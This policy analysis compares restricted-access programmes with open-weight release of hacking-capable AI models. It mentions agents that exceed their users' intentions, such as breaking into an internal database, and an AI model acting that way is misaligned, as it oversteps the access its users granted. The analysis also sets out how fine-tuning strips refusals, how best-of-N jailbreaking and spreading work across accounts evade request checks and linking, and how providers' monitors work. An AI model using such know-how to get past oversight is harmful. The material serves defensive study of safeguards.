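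The comparison with proprietary models is more doubtful. A proprietary model can be on general sale while its hacking ability is available only to approved customers, as with Fable and Mythos. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot's principle looks considerably weaker because, when the company published K3.1 Pro's weights, everyone with enough hardware got a level of hacking ability that the public had never had from Anthropic.

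### Why missing knowledge outlasts a usage policy

A developer enforces its usage policy through users' accounts, so it cannot enforce the policy on a copy of the model on someone else's computer. The licence that comes with the weights may still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to discover the breach and take the user to court.

Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them quickly by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on examples they choose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment to the weights, consistently undo existing protections. This is probably because safety training teaches a model to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove it, so fine-tuning only has to reverse the refusals. If the model never learned the material, an attacker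 has to find the missing data and train the model on it.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without dual-use biology. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words on a list of terms typical of the unwanted material. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
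2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to discard, so that the models would not lose harmless biology merely because it used words like "pathogen".

The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the initial training text. The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The filtered models answered far fewer of these correctly than the unfiltered models, but did as well on all the other tests.

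The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training withstood. This is a strong result, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train each model. An organisation able to run a large open model could probably carry out such an attack if it had the right documents.

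The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that found it. Adding another protection helped, but none of the combinations tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

That weakness matters more for hacking than for biology. A coding agent normally reads the target's source code and can look up documentation, so it may not need to remember much about a particular vulnerability. Moonshot also removed its data after the model's initial training was complete, whereas O'Brien and colleagues kept the unwanted text out from the start. Their result is good evidence for the general principle but fairly weak evidence about how long the 9.5-point loss would withstand a determined attempt to reverse it.

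Later work suggests that developers could make the removal of dangerous knowledge last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in and trained models on text with the medical content filtered out. During training, they also regularly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. At a billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Both experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than K3.1 Pro. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. This is encouraging, although those models were far smaller than K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

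Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering training data. The same paper cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral proteins. It also mentions a training technique that produces two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. A developer of open models could use this to run something like a trusted-access programme, as long as the stronger version did not leak.

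Removing a capability from a model also takes it from defenders, unless the developer offers a second model that keeps it. OpenAI can loosen Astra's safeguards for an approved security team and keep them on for everyone else. But a security team that downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same reduced capability as a criminal who downloads it, and either would have to retrain the model to restore what was removed.

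### How assessors score the developers' frameworks

Moonshot judged its model partly by what competitors had already released. Other developers use similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the Critical threshold, is one example. Unlike a usage policy, which binds customers, a safety framework is supposed to bind the developer, for example by requiring stronger safeguards before it releases a more dangerous model.

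Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each, supporting the scores with quotations and reasons.

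Anthropic came top with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal just by copying each other. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
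|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Several findings bear directly on self-enforcement. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive responsible for risk.

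Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken industry standards over time. Moonshot's reasoning has the same problem. If each developer may release whatever is slightly less dangerous than the best model already available, every release makes the next one easier to justify, even if all developers follow the rule.

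The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and that some of the scoring is subjective. Anthropic's score of 34%, for example, does not mean that it controls a third of its risks. SaferAI also based the criteria on its own earlier risk-management scheme, so a company could reasonably disagree about what deserves the most weight. The assessment is most useful for the specific gaps it identifies, which anyone can check against the documents. It predates the 2026 releases, and the companies may have revised their frameworks since.

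Some of these documents now have legal force. Developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise merely to "consider" a pause, so the law gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague.

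## How each form of release changes exposure to misuse

Few developers say in their safety frameworks how much misuse they would accept, so there is no agreed standard for judging either form of release. A simple formula still makes it possible to compare them:

expected serious misuse = users × share who are hostile × chance that safeguards fail × harm the capability allows

A trusted-access programme mainly reduces the number of people who can use a model. Counting people is better than counting accounts, because a whole team may share one company's account, and a dishonest customer may let strangers use theirs.

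Vetting lowers the share of users who are hostile. Without it, criminals would probably make up a larger share of users in a trusted-access programme than in a general release, because they have more reason to seek a version that writes exploits than one that refuses.

Refusals, classifiers and bans lower the chance that a hostile user succeeds, but trusted-access programmes deliberately raise it again so that defenders can do their work.

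The last factor is how much harm each successful misuse does. A developer can reduce it by selling only the model's findings or by making the model less capable, as Moonshot tried to do by leaving out security data. Only the harm the model adds should count. An attacker who can get the same exploit from an open-weight model gains little by stealing access to Mythos.

### An example with invented numbers

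All the numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose a developer sells a model to 1,000,000 people and 1 in 10,000 of them is hostile, which makes 100 hostile users. If 5% of those 100 get past the safeguards, the general release leads to 5 cases of serious misuse.

The developer also gives looser safeguards to 10,000 approved users. Vetting has worked well enough that only 1 in 100,000 of them is dishonest, an average of 0.1 members across the programme. But thieves take over 1 in 2,000 accounts, or five accounts. Because the safeguards are loose, 90% of dishonest members and thieves get what they want. Dishonest members therefore account for 0.09 cases of misuse and thieves for 4.5, or about 4.6 in total.

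The programme has a hundredth of the users and almost the same amount of misuse, and account theft causes 98% of it. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change to the invented example | General release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Half as many stolen accounts | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| No dishonest members at all | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ten times as many approved users | 5.0 | 45.9 |
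| Each restricted case does three times the harm | 5.0 | 13.8 (in harm equal to general cases) |
| A widely shared jailbreak lets 50% through | 50.0 | 4.6 |

Better vetting hardly changes the result, but only because the example assumes that vetting already works. If the developer accepted every applicant and 1 in 100 was hostile, those members alone would cause 90 cases.

The comparison also depends heavily on how much harm each case of misuse does. If each case under restricted release did just 9% more harm than one under general release, the restricted release would be more dangerous. With half as many stolen accounts, each restricted case would have to do more than twice the harm for that to be true. Harm per case can differ even when both groups use the same underlying model, as with Fable and Mythos, because someone who gets past a public filter may get one answer before the next block,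 while a thief with an approved account can work for hours with few interruptions.

Attackers steal accounts one at a time, whereas a single jailbreak can work for every hostile user at once. The average harm from a general release can therefore stay low for months and then rise tenfold in a week. Averaging also gives ten small frauds the same weight as one attack that does ten times the damage, which a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably reject.

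The assumed 90% is close to the 95% of advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed, and the assumed 5% is somewhat below the 8.5% of jailbreak prompts that got past GPT-6 Astra's refusals alone. The rate of account theft is a guess, and the result depends on it. The example also counts every thief as hostile, though some may only be curious.

Developers now run both forms at once, so the total in the example is the sum of the two figures, or 9.6 cases. Loosening the safeguards for all one million users instead would lead to 90. By this measure, a separate programme is a far safer way to help defenders than weaker safeguards for everyone, even if thieves get some of the accounts. The gap shrinks as the programme grows, and a programme for the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic has in mind would need much better account security than the one in the example.

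### Routes to misuse and the rules against them

The formula does not distinguish between the ways a hostile person can gain access to a model. Most of these ways matter much more in a trusted-access programme, because under general release a hostile person can simply sign up.

| Route | Under general release | Under a trusted-access programme | Programme rule meant to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
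| Dishonest applicants | Anyone can join, and some open many accounts under false names | The applicant has to deceive the developer | Identity and business checks, with more evidence for higher tiers |
| Insiders | An employee gains little over opening a private account | An employee of an approved firm gets looser safeguards | Background checks, limits on users, named teams |
| Contractors | As for insiders | Outside workers may use a client's approved access | Outside testing firms must apply themselves |
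| Stolen credentials | The thief can hide behind another customer's name | The thief also avoids vetting | Strict sign-in and key rules, and a duty to report suspected misuse |
| Resale | Useful mainly to people whom the developer has banned or does not serve | Unvetted buyers get looser safeguards | No selling of access, and no serving of customers without approval |
| Failed safeguards | The main route | Fewer safeguards remain to stop a hostile user | Bans on the worst uses in every tier, data retention, rewards for reporting jailbreaks |

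OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian edition of the application form for businesses, includes a contract under which applicants commit a material breach if they give false or misleading information or fail to tell OpenAI when the information changes. The duty to report changes is useful if, for example, an approved security firm comes under new owners. These terms probably do more to keep real firms honest than to deter criminals with fake companies, who will not worry much about breach of contract. OpenAI states in the introduction that it does not expect the programme's checks to prevent all misuse.

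Anthropic is moving Project Glasswing's members to Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models. This spares trusted partners some paperwork, but who has the most permissive access still depends on judgements Anthropic made in the spring, before it had published any criteria for Mythos.

To limit misuse by insiders, Anthropic lets organisations in the two upper tiers add only people from the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, even those who never use the model. Defense Access, by contrast, has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan for smaller companies it applies to everyone in the organisation. A company on that plan that wants to give its security engineers Mythos with reduced safeguards must also give it to its accountants. This extends access to people who don't need it, though the risk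 may be acceptable because Defense Access unlocks less than the upper tiers do.

Contractors often work for several companies, and no single client controls all their devices and accounts. Anthropic therefore tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. Under OpenAI's contract, a business may give access only to its own personnel who need it. The government version of the programme does admit contractors if they work solely within the approved government scope.

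Stolen credentials can give unvetted people access to an approved account, so both developers set sign-in and key rules for these accounts. OpenAI also gives businesses a financial reason to prevent misuse. A member is responsible for all use of its approved credentials, must report suspected misuse immediately, and must cover third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses the credentials in violation of the terms. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a five-person testing firm.

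Resale changes both the number of users and the share who are hostile. If one approved customer secretly sells access to 100 people, the developer still sees one customer, and none of the buyers has been vetted. Both developers forbid this, but neither can stop a customer from passing on an answer, so they depend on noticing unusual use to enforce their rules.

Safeguards can fail under both forms of release. OpenAI keeps some safeguards on even for Daybreak Red. Anthropic lets outside testers attack its classifiers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in these systems, some of them after release. That work covered older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

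Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites accepted researchers to report universal jailbreaks, which reliably get forbidden answers to any question. These jailbreaks could raise the general-release figure from 5 cases to 50, so it makes sense to look for them first.

Outside platforms complicate all of these rules because another company stands between the developer and the user. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models where it had less direct view of the user, the environment or the purpose, especially on third-party platforms. Anthropic allows its two lower tiers on such platforms but not Specialized Access. Earlier in April, Anthropic lost control of some access to Mythos Preview through an outside company.

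### The Mythos Preview incident

A small group of outsiders was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorisation on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and one anonymous source. The group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

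The outsiders belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they reached Mythos through a third-party vendor's environment, with help from a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

By the time of Bloomberg's report, the group had used Mythos regularly for about two weeks, reportedly never for hacking. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the tasks as harmless. The group said it was acting out of curiosity, but SiliconANGLE also reported that it had stayed away from offensive tasks to avoid detection. If so, fear of monitoring may have prevented some misuse. Making only ordinary requests may also have helped the group go unnoticed, since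 they give a developer little reason to examine an account.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The statement did not confirm the details of the group's story. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

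Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the failure considerably worse. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it remains unclear whether that claim is true and when the access ended.

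The known consequences were mostly political. Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense at the time for labelling it a supply-chain risk, and its case rested partly on the claim that it controlled its strongest models carefully. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) pointed out that the incident helped officials who argued the opposite. Financial regulators were already paying attention to Mythos, and Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that the Reserve Bank of Australia was working with other authorities to assess what the model meant for the financial system.

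Concerns about unauthorised Chinese access were among the reasons for the government's June directive against Anthropic, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Officials have not published evidence of such access, and nothing public connects their concern to the Discord group. The April incident did not stop Anthropic from enlarging Project Glasswing six weeks after Bloomberg's report.

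### How much one leak can show

The incident is good evidence that restricted access can fail immediately and without a sophisticated attack. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed "at its weakest link". Better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have helped, because the contractor evaluated models for Anthropic. A realistic count of users therefore has to include the listed partner organisations, suppliers, evaluators and anyone else with working credentials.

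David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". His estimate is plausible for more than 50 organisations, some of them among the largest in the world. His prediction of a leak also fits the formula, in which the number of stolen accounts grows with the total.

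Publicity may have made an attempt at unauthorised access more likely. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's marketing of Mythos to a challenge in a hacking contest. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, reported that the group had apparently made many attempts before it got in. A developer that announces a model too dangerous to sell should probably expect such attempts and control its suppliers' access before the announcement.

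One leak is very weak evidence of how often leaks happen. If leaks occur at random and this was the only one in those two weeks, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 every two weeks. That range includes both a rare accident and a serious, continuing problem. There may also have been other leaks, because the public learned of this group when someone talked to a reporter, and a spy or professional criminal would have kept quiet.

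Lindner went further and concluded that if a random online forum had got in, China had too. The incident makes this somewhat more likely, because it suggests that the barrier was low, and a state has far more resources than a group of hobbyists. But it doesn't prove that China got in, and Lindner offered no direct evidence that it did.

There is also no public evidence that the group harmed anyone, or that it copied the weights, which would have been much worse. In the formula's terms, the number of people with unauthorised access rose, but known serious misuse stayed at zero.

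The Next Web argued that the leak undermined the defenders' head start "without entirely defeating it", which seems right. A general release in April would have ended the head start completely, since Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted. The same hobbyists would have had access to Mythos Preview, along with any criminal who paid for it. The leak therefore supports tighter control of suppliers more than it supports a general release.

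The Cyber Verification Program's current rules would close only part of this gap. They require approved customers to protect their accounts and keep outside testers off them, but the contractor in April was working on Anthropic's side, not a customer's. Anthropic's suppliers were a weak point again in October, when researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights.

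## What each form of release lets the developer see

Monitoring can deter misuse, as it may have done with the Discord group in April, and it lets the developer ban people who aren't deterred. Both require the developer to see enough of what its customers do. How much it sees depends partly on the form of release and partly on what each customer's contract allows it to store.

### Request checks, linking and human investigation

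Developers monitor use at three levels. In a request check, a blocking classifier screens a single request or answer as it passes through. This needs no stored data, so it also works for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). In linking, software compares activity across sessions and accounts to find patterns no single request would show, so someone has to store the requests for a while. In a human investigation, a person reads what the software flagged and decides whether it was an attack, a false alarm or an honest customer doing something unusual.

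Request checks miss attacks split into harmless-looking parts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters this example, published in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions for routine work, so a classifier that sees one conversation at a time has no good reason to block them, and a stricter classifier would mostly annoy administrators.

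Repeated attempts are also hard to catch by checking each request separately. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A check that blocks 299 of 300 variations has still failed, but a developer who saw all 300 together would easily notice the attack. Misuse of a company's stolen key is similarly hard to detect, because each request can look ordinary and only the change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft.

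Linking can fail if an attacker spreads the parts of a task over several accounts or several developers' models, or waits between steps until the developer has deleted its records of the earlier ones.

### Why most flags are false

Human investigators are needed because even a very good detector is usually wrong when it flags something. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

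- true flags: 100 × 99% = 99
- false flags: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
- share of flags that are right: 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%

Harmless requests outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than there are hostile requests. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find 99 hostile requests. If the developer blocked every flagged request without review, it would stop 101 harmless requests for each hostile one.

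Linking requests by account can improve this a great deal. Suppose the million requests came from 10,000 accounts that sent 100 each, and that five of those accounts each sent 20 hostile requests. An innocent account would get one false flag on average, while a hostile one would get about 20 flags. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least ten flags, it will find all five hostile accounts, and the chance that it will also investigate any innocent account is less than one in 1,000.

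In practice the detector's mistakes are not random, as that calculation assumes they are. Professional penetration testers routinely ask for exploits and set off the detector every time. If 50 of the innocent accounts belong to such testers, the developer has 55 accounts to investigate, only five of them hostile. Adding more detectors of the same kind won't separate the testers from the thieves, because both ask for much the same things.

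Knowing who the customers are helps a reviewer sort the flagged accounts. Suppose 45 of the 50 testers belong to a trusted-access programme and their flagged requests fit the work they declared, such as testing a client's mail servers. The reviewer can clear those 45 fairly quickly and look closely at the other ten accounts, of which five belong to the remaining testers and five are hostile.

The same information can also mislead the reviewer. If a thief takes over an approved tester's account and makes the kind of requests the tester would make, the reviewer will probably clear the thief too. A declared purpose is most useful when someone's requests don't fit it, such as when a malware-analysis firm's account is suddenly used to break into a bank. It is of little use against a dishonest applicant who declared a purpose that fits their requests.

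### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Linking and human investigation both need stored data, but some of the developers' most valuable customers had contracts that forbade storing it. Anthropic overrode those terms for its strongest models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company designates certain models with abilities well beyond those of earlier ones, and requires prompts and answers to be available for at least 30 days wherever customers use those models. The six models now designated are versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

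The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans or for most businesses, because Anthropic already stored their data. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept storage, for example in a separate workspace, or stay on older models.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems search the stored text for signs of harm, and by default no employee can read it. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

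Anthropic's main reason for storing data was that it needed to link requests to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, state espionage and extortion campaigns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials. These are good reasons to store data for some time, but they don't explain why the period is 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued only for a "meaningful period". OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse logs for up to 30 days, so the number may be an industry habit.

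Many businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Law firms and drug companies restrict who may read privileged documents or safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those permitted. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. It also says that storing such data violates European privacy law, which is too strong as a general statement, because that law allows companies to store personal data with a valid legal basis.

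Anthropic had predicted this in an August risk report quoted by Axios. The company called the rule essential but expected it to be "unpopular with customers" and a risk to the business, especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI announced a different approach within about a week.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that links activity without letting its staff read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for ZDR customers looked at one interaction at a time. Private Safety Processing (PSP) extends them as follows:

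1. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If the systems find a risk, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can look into the alert using its own records, and can appeal by choosing to show OpenAI the relevant text.

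*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses technologies that could let software read text that the company running the software cannot. One is confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from whoever operates the machine. Another is remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to an outsider which program it is running. With both, a customer could check that only a monitoring program reads the customer's data.

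Under PSP, OpenAI can still punish an account but is much less able to tell whether the account deserves it. An employee who sees that an account has triggered a severe cybersecurity alert has nothing to read that would distinguish an attack from a false alarm. This is a serious loss, because about 99% of individual flags in the invented example were false. OpenAI has to depend on the customer to share its records. An honest customer has good reason to do so, so a refusal would be some evidence of misuse.

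OpenAI's systems scan uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and retain suspected cases for manual review, even for customers with ZDR. Under its current data terms, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store that customer's flagged requests and have people read them, but it must give the customer written notice in advance. The notice will probably be welcome to a company whose account has been stolen, but it also gives a company that is deliberately misusing the models a warning to stop.

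### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security noted that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their approval doesn't show that smaller firms will find the system as convenient.

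EFS customers can choose any combination of three options. They can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys, and have software do all the review on Anthropic's side. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

Anthropic's software searches a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The monitoring also covers agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can load into its alert system. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so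 the team has to look up the original text in its own storage.

EFS differs from PSP most in who learns of a problem. Anthropic sends EFS flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do about them. For stolen credentials this is arguably better than review by Anthropic, because the company's own security team can ask an engineer in person whether the requests were really theirs. However, the customer has to staff the queue of alerts. If the customer is hostile, EFS sends the warning to the people who should least have it. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of such an alert.

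Splitting the data among customers may also make it harder to link related activity. A criminal who uses keys stolen from three companies leaves part of the trail in each company's storage, and each security team can see only its own company's part. Anthropic said in September that detection requires comparing activity across accounts, but it does not explain in its announcement whether EFS can do this across customers.

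From September until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR. The exemption covers only their own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for instance after misuse. The usage policy, request checks and enforcement systems still apply, but Anthropic stores nothing for linking, which it had called essential in August. It presumably judged that an established bank, for example, was unlikely to attack anyone. That is reasonable, but someone who stole the bank's key would benefit from the same exemption.

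The table compares these arrangements. The EFS row assumes that the customer has chosen all three options.

| Arrangement | Who stores the data | Who holds the keys | Who sees a flag | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, on Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic; eligible customers can use their own | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| Temporary ZDR on Fable | Anthropic keeps nothing after processing | Not applicable | Anthropic's real-time systems | Anthropic |
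| PSP with customer storage | Customer | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity | Customer and OpenAI |
| PSP with OpenAI storage | OpenAI | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity | Customer and OpenAI |
| EFS | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer; Anthropic's request checks still apply |

Customers who hold their own encryption keys have some control over the monitoring. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a customer can use its key to remove Anthropic's access to the stored data. This would presumably also prevent the monitoring software from reading the data, and Anthropic's remedy would be to stop serving the customer.

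### Neither system is open to everyone yet

As of early December 2026, a business cannot simply switch on either system. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that the phased rollout of EFS began on 23 November and that customers must keep their prompts and answers on their own servers for 30 days. Anthropic calls this stage a public beta, but its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page says that submitting the request form does not guarantee access. Support is not yet available for customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models.

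OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September. It now lists ZDR with PSP as an option in its data terms and has published a setup guide and a technical white paper. A customer still needs OpenAI's approval for ZDR and must configure its own storage and meet further technical requirements. The terms also describe a version in which OpenAI stores the data in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI can move a ZDR customer to this version for a given model after notifying the customer in writing.

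Even without these systems, a provider can still see some account activity under ZDR. OpenAI's terms treat account details, billing information and usage statistics separately from customer content, so a provider can notice when an account that normally sends 500 requests a day sends 50,000 overnight. That could expose a careless thief but would reveal little about what the thief was doing. Willing advises buyers to ask exactly which logs, metadata and safety signals a "zero retention" contract covers. The answer also matters to anyone judging how well the provider can detect misuse.

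### Cloud resellers, products built on the API and open weights

Many businesses access a model through a cloud company they already use, and this changes who can see their requests. If they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's platform for AI agents, Amazon or Google keeps the data stored under the 30-day rule. Pogorelec reports that with EFS on Bedrock or on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company also runs the safeguards, and all the data stays inside its systems.

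Amazon also sells access through the separate Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles stored data just as it does for direct customers. Anthropic can therefore see much more of one company's activity than another's, even if both say they "use Claude on Amazon". Attackers could exploit this by splitting their work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API. Amazon and Anthropic would then have to share what they knew to see the whole pattern.

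When a product is built on an API, only the product company knows who each user is, even if it sends the developer an identifier for each one. OpenAI makes its ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Anthropic lets some products built on Claude offer ZDR on Fable to their own business customers, so a request can come from an organisation that Anthropic has never dealt with and leave no stored text.

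A developer that releases a model's weights cannot see how people use the model on their own machines. A company that hosts the model for others could keep logs and investigate abuse, but the developer would not automatically have access to those logs. Moonshot, for instance, would not automatically have access to a host's logs of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Route to the model | What the developer can see | Who can investigate a pattern |
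|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, ordinary account | Account details and, typically, 30 days of requests and answers | The developer |
| Developer's API with ZDR alone | Account details, usage figures and each request during processing | The customer, if it keeps records |
| Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud | Probably much less, since stored data stays with the cloud company | The cloud company, or the customer under EFS |
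| Product built on the API | The product's traffic, with user identifiers if the product company sends them | The product company, with the developer if it stores data |
| Open weights | Nothing | Whoever runs the copy |

### Whether restricted access means better monitoring

A developer can probably watch 200 carefully chosen customers better than millions of strangers if the 200 let it store their data, as Anthropic's verification programme for security teams normally requires. The developer knows who the 200 are and what they said they would do, and it has fewer accounts to investigate.

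How much a developer can see of a customer's requests depends on the data terms, and developers tend to give the most private terms to the customers they trust most. A vetted customer can therefore be less visible than someone who has just signed up with a credit card. OpenAI, for example, logs a hobbyist's API requests for up to 30 days by default, but keeps no such log for a bank it has approved for zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR is not available on ChatGPT's consumer plans.

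For a model with full safeguards this may be acceptable, since the bank is much less likely than the stranger to be hostile. Combining ZDR with loosened safeguards would be much worse, because a thief who took over the account would get the most help and leave the least evidence. Anthropic's temporary exemption avoids this combination by covering Fable but not Mythos. However, Europa Press describes EFS as covering both models, so a security firm with Mythos could end up reviewing its own alerts. An honest firm would review them well, but if the firm had lied to get access, nobody else would learn that the software had flagged it.

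Detectors also work less well inside a programme for security professionals. In another invented example, approved members send 10,000 requests, of which ten are hostile, ten times the share in the first example. The detector again catches 99% of the hostile requests, but it also flags half of the honest ones because they involve exploits. That produces about 10 true flags and 4,995 false ones, so only 0.2% of flags are right, compared with 1% for the general public. Request checks therefore contribute very little, and the developer has to rely on linking, on members' declared purposes and on people who have time to read.

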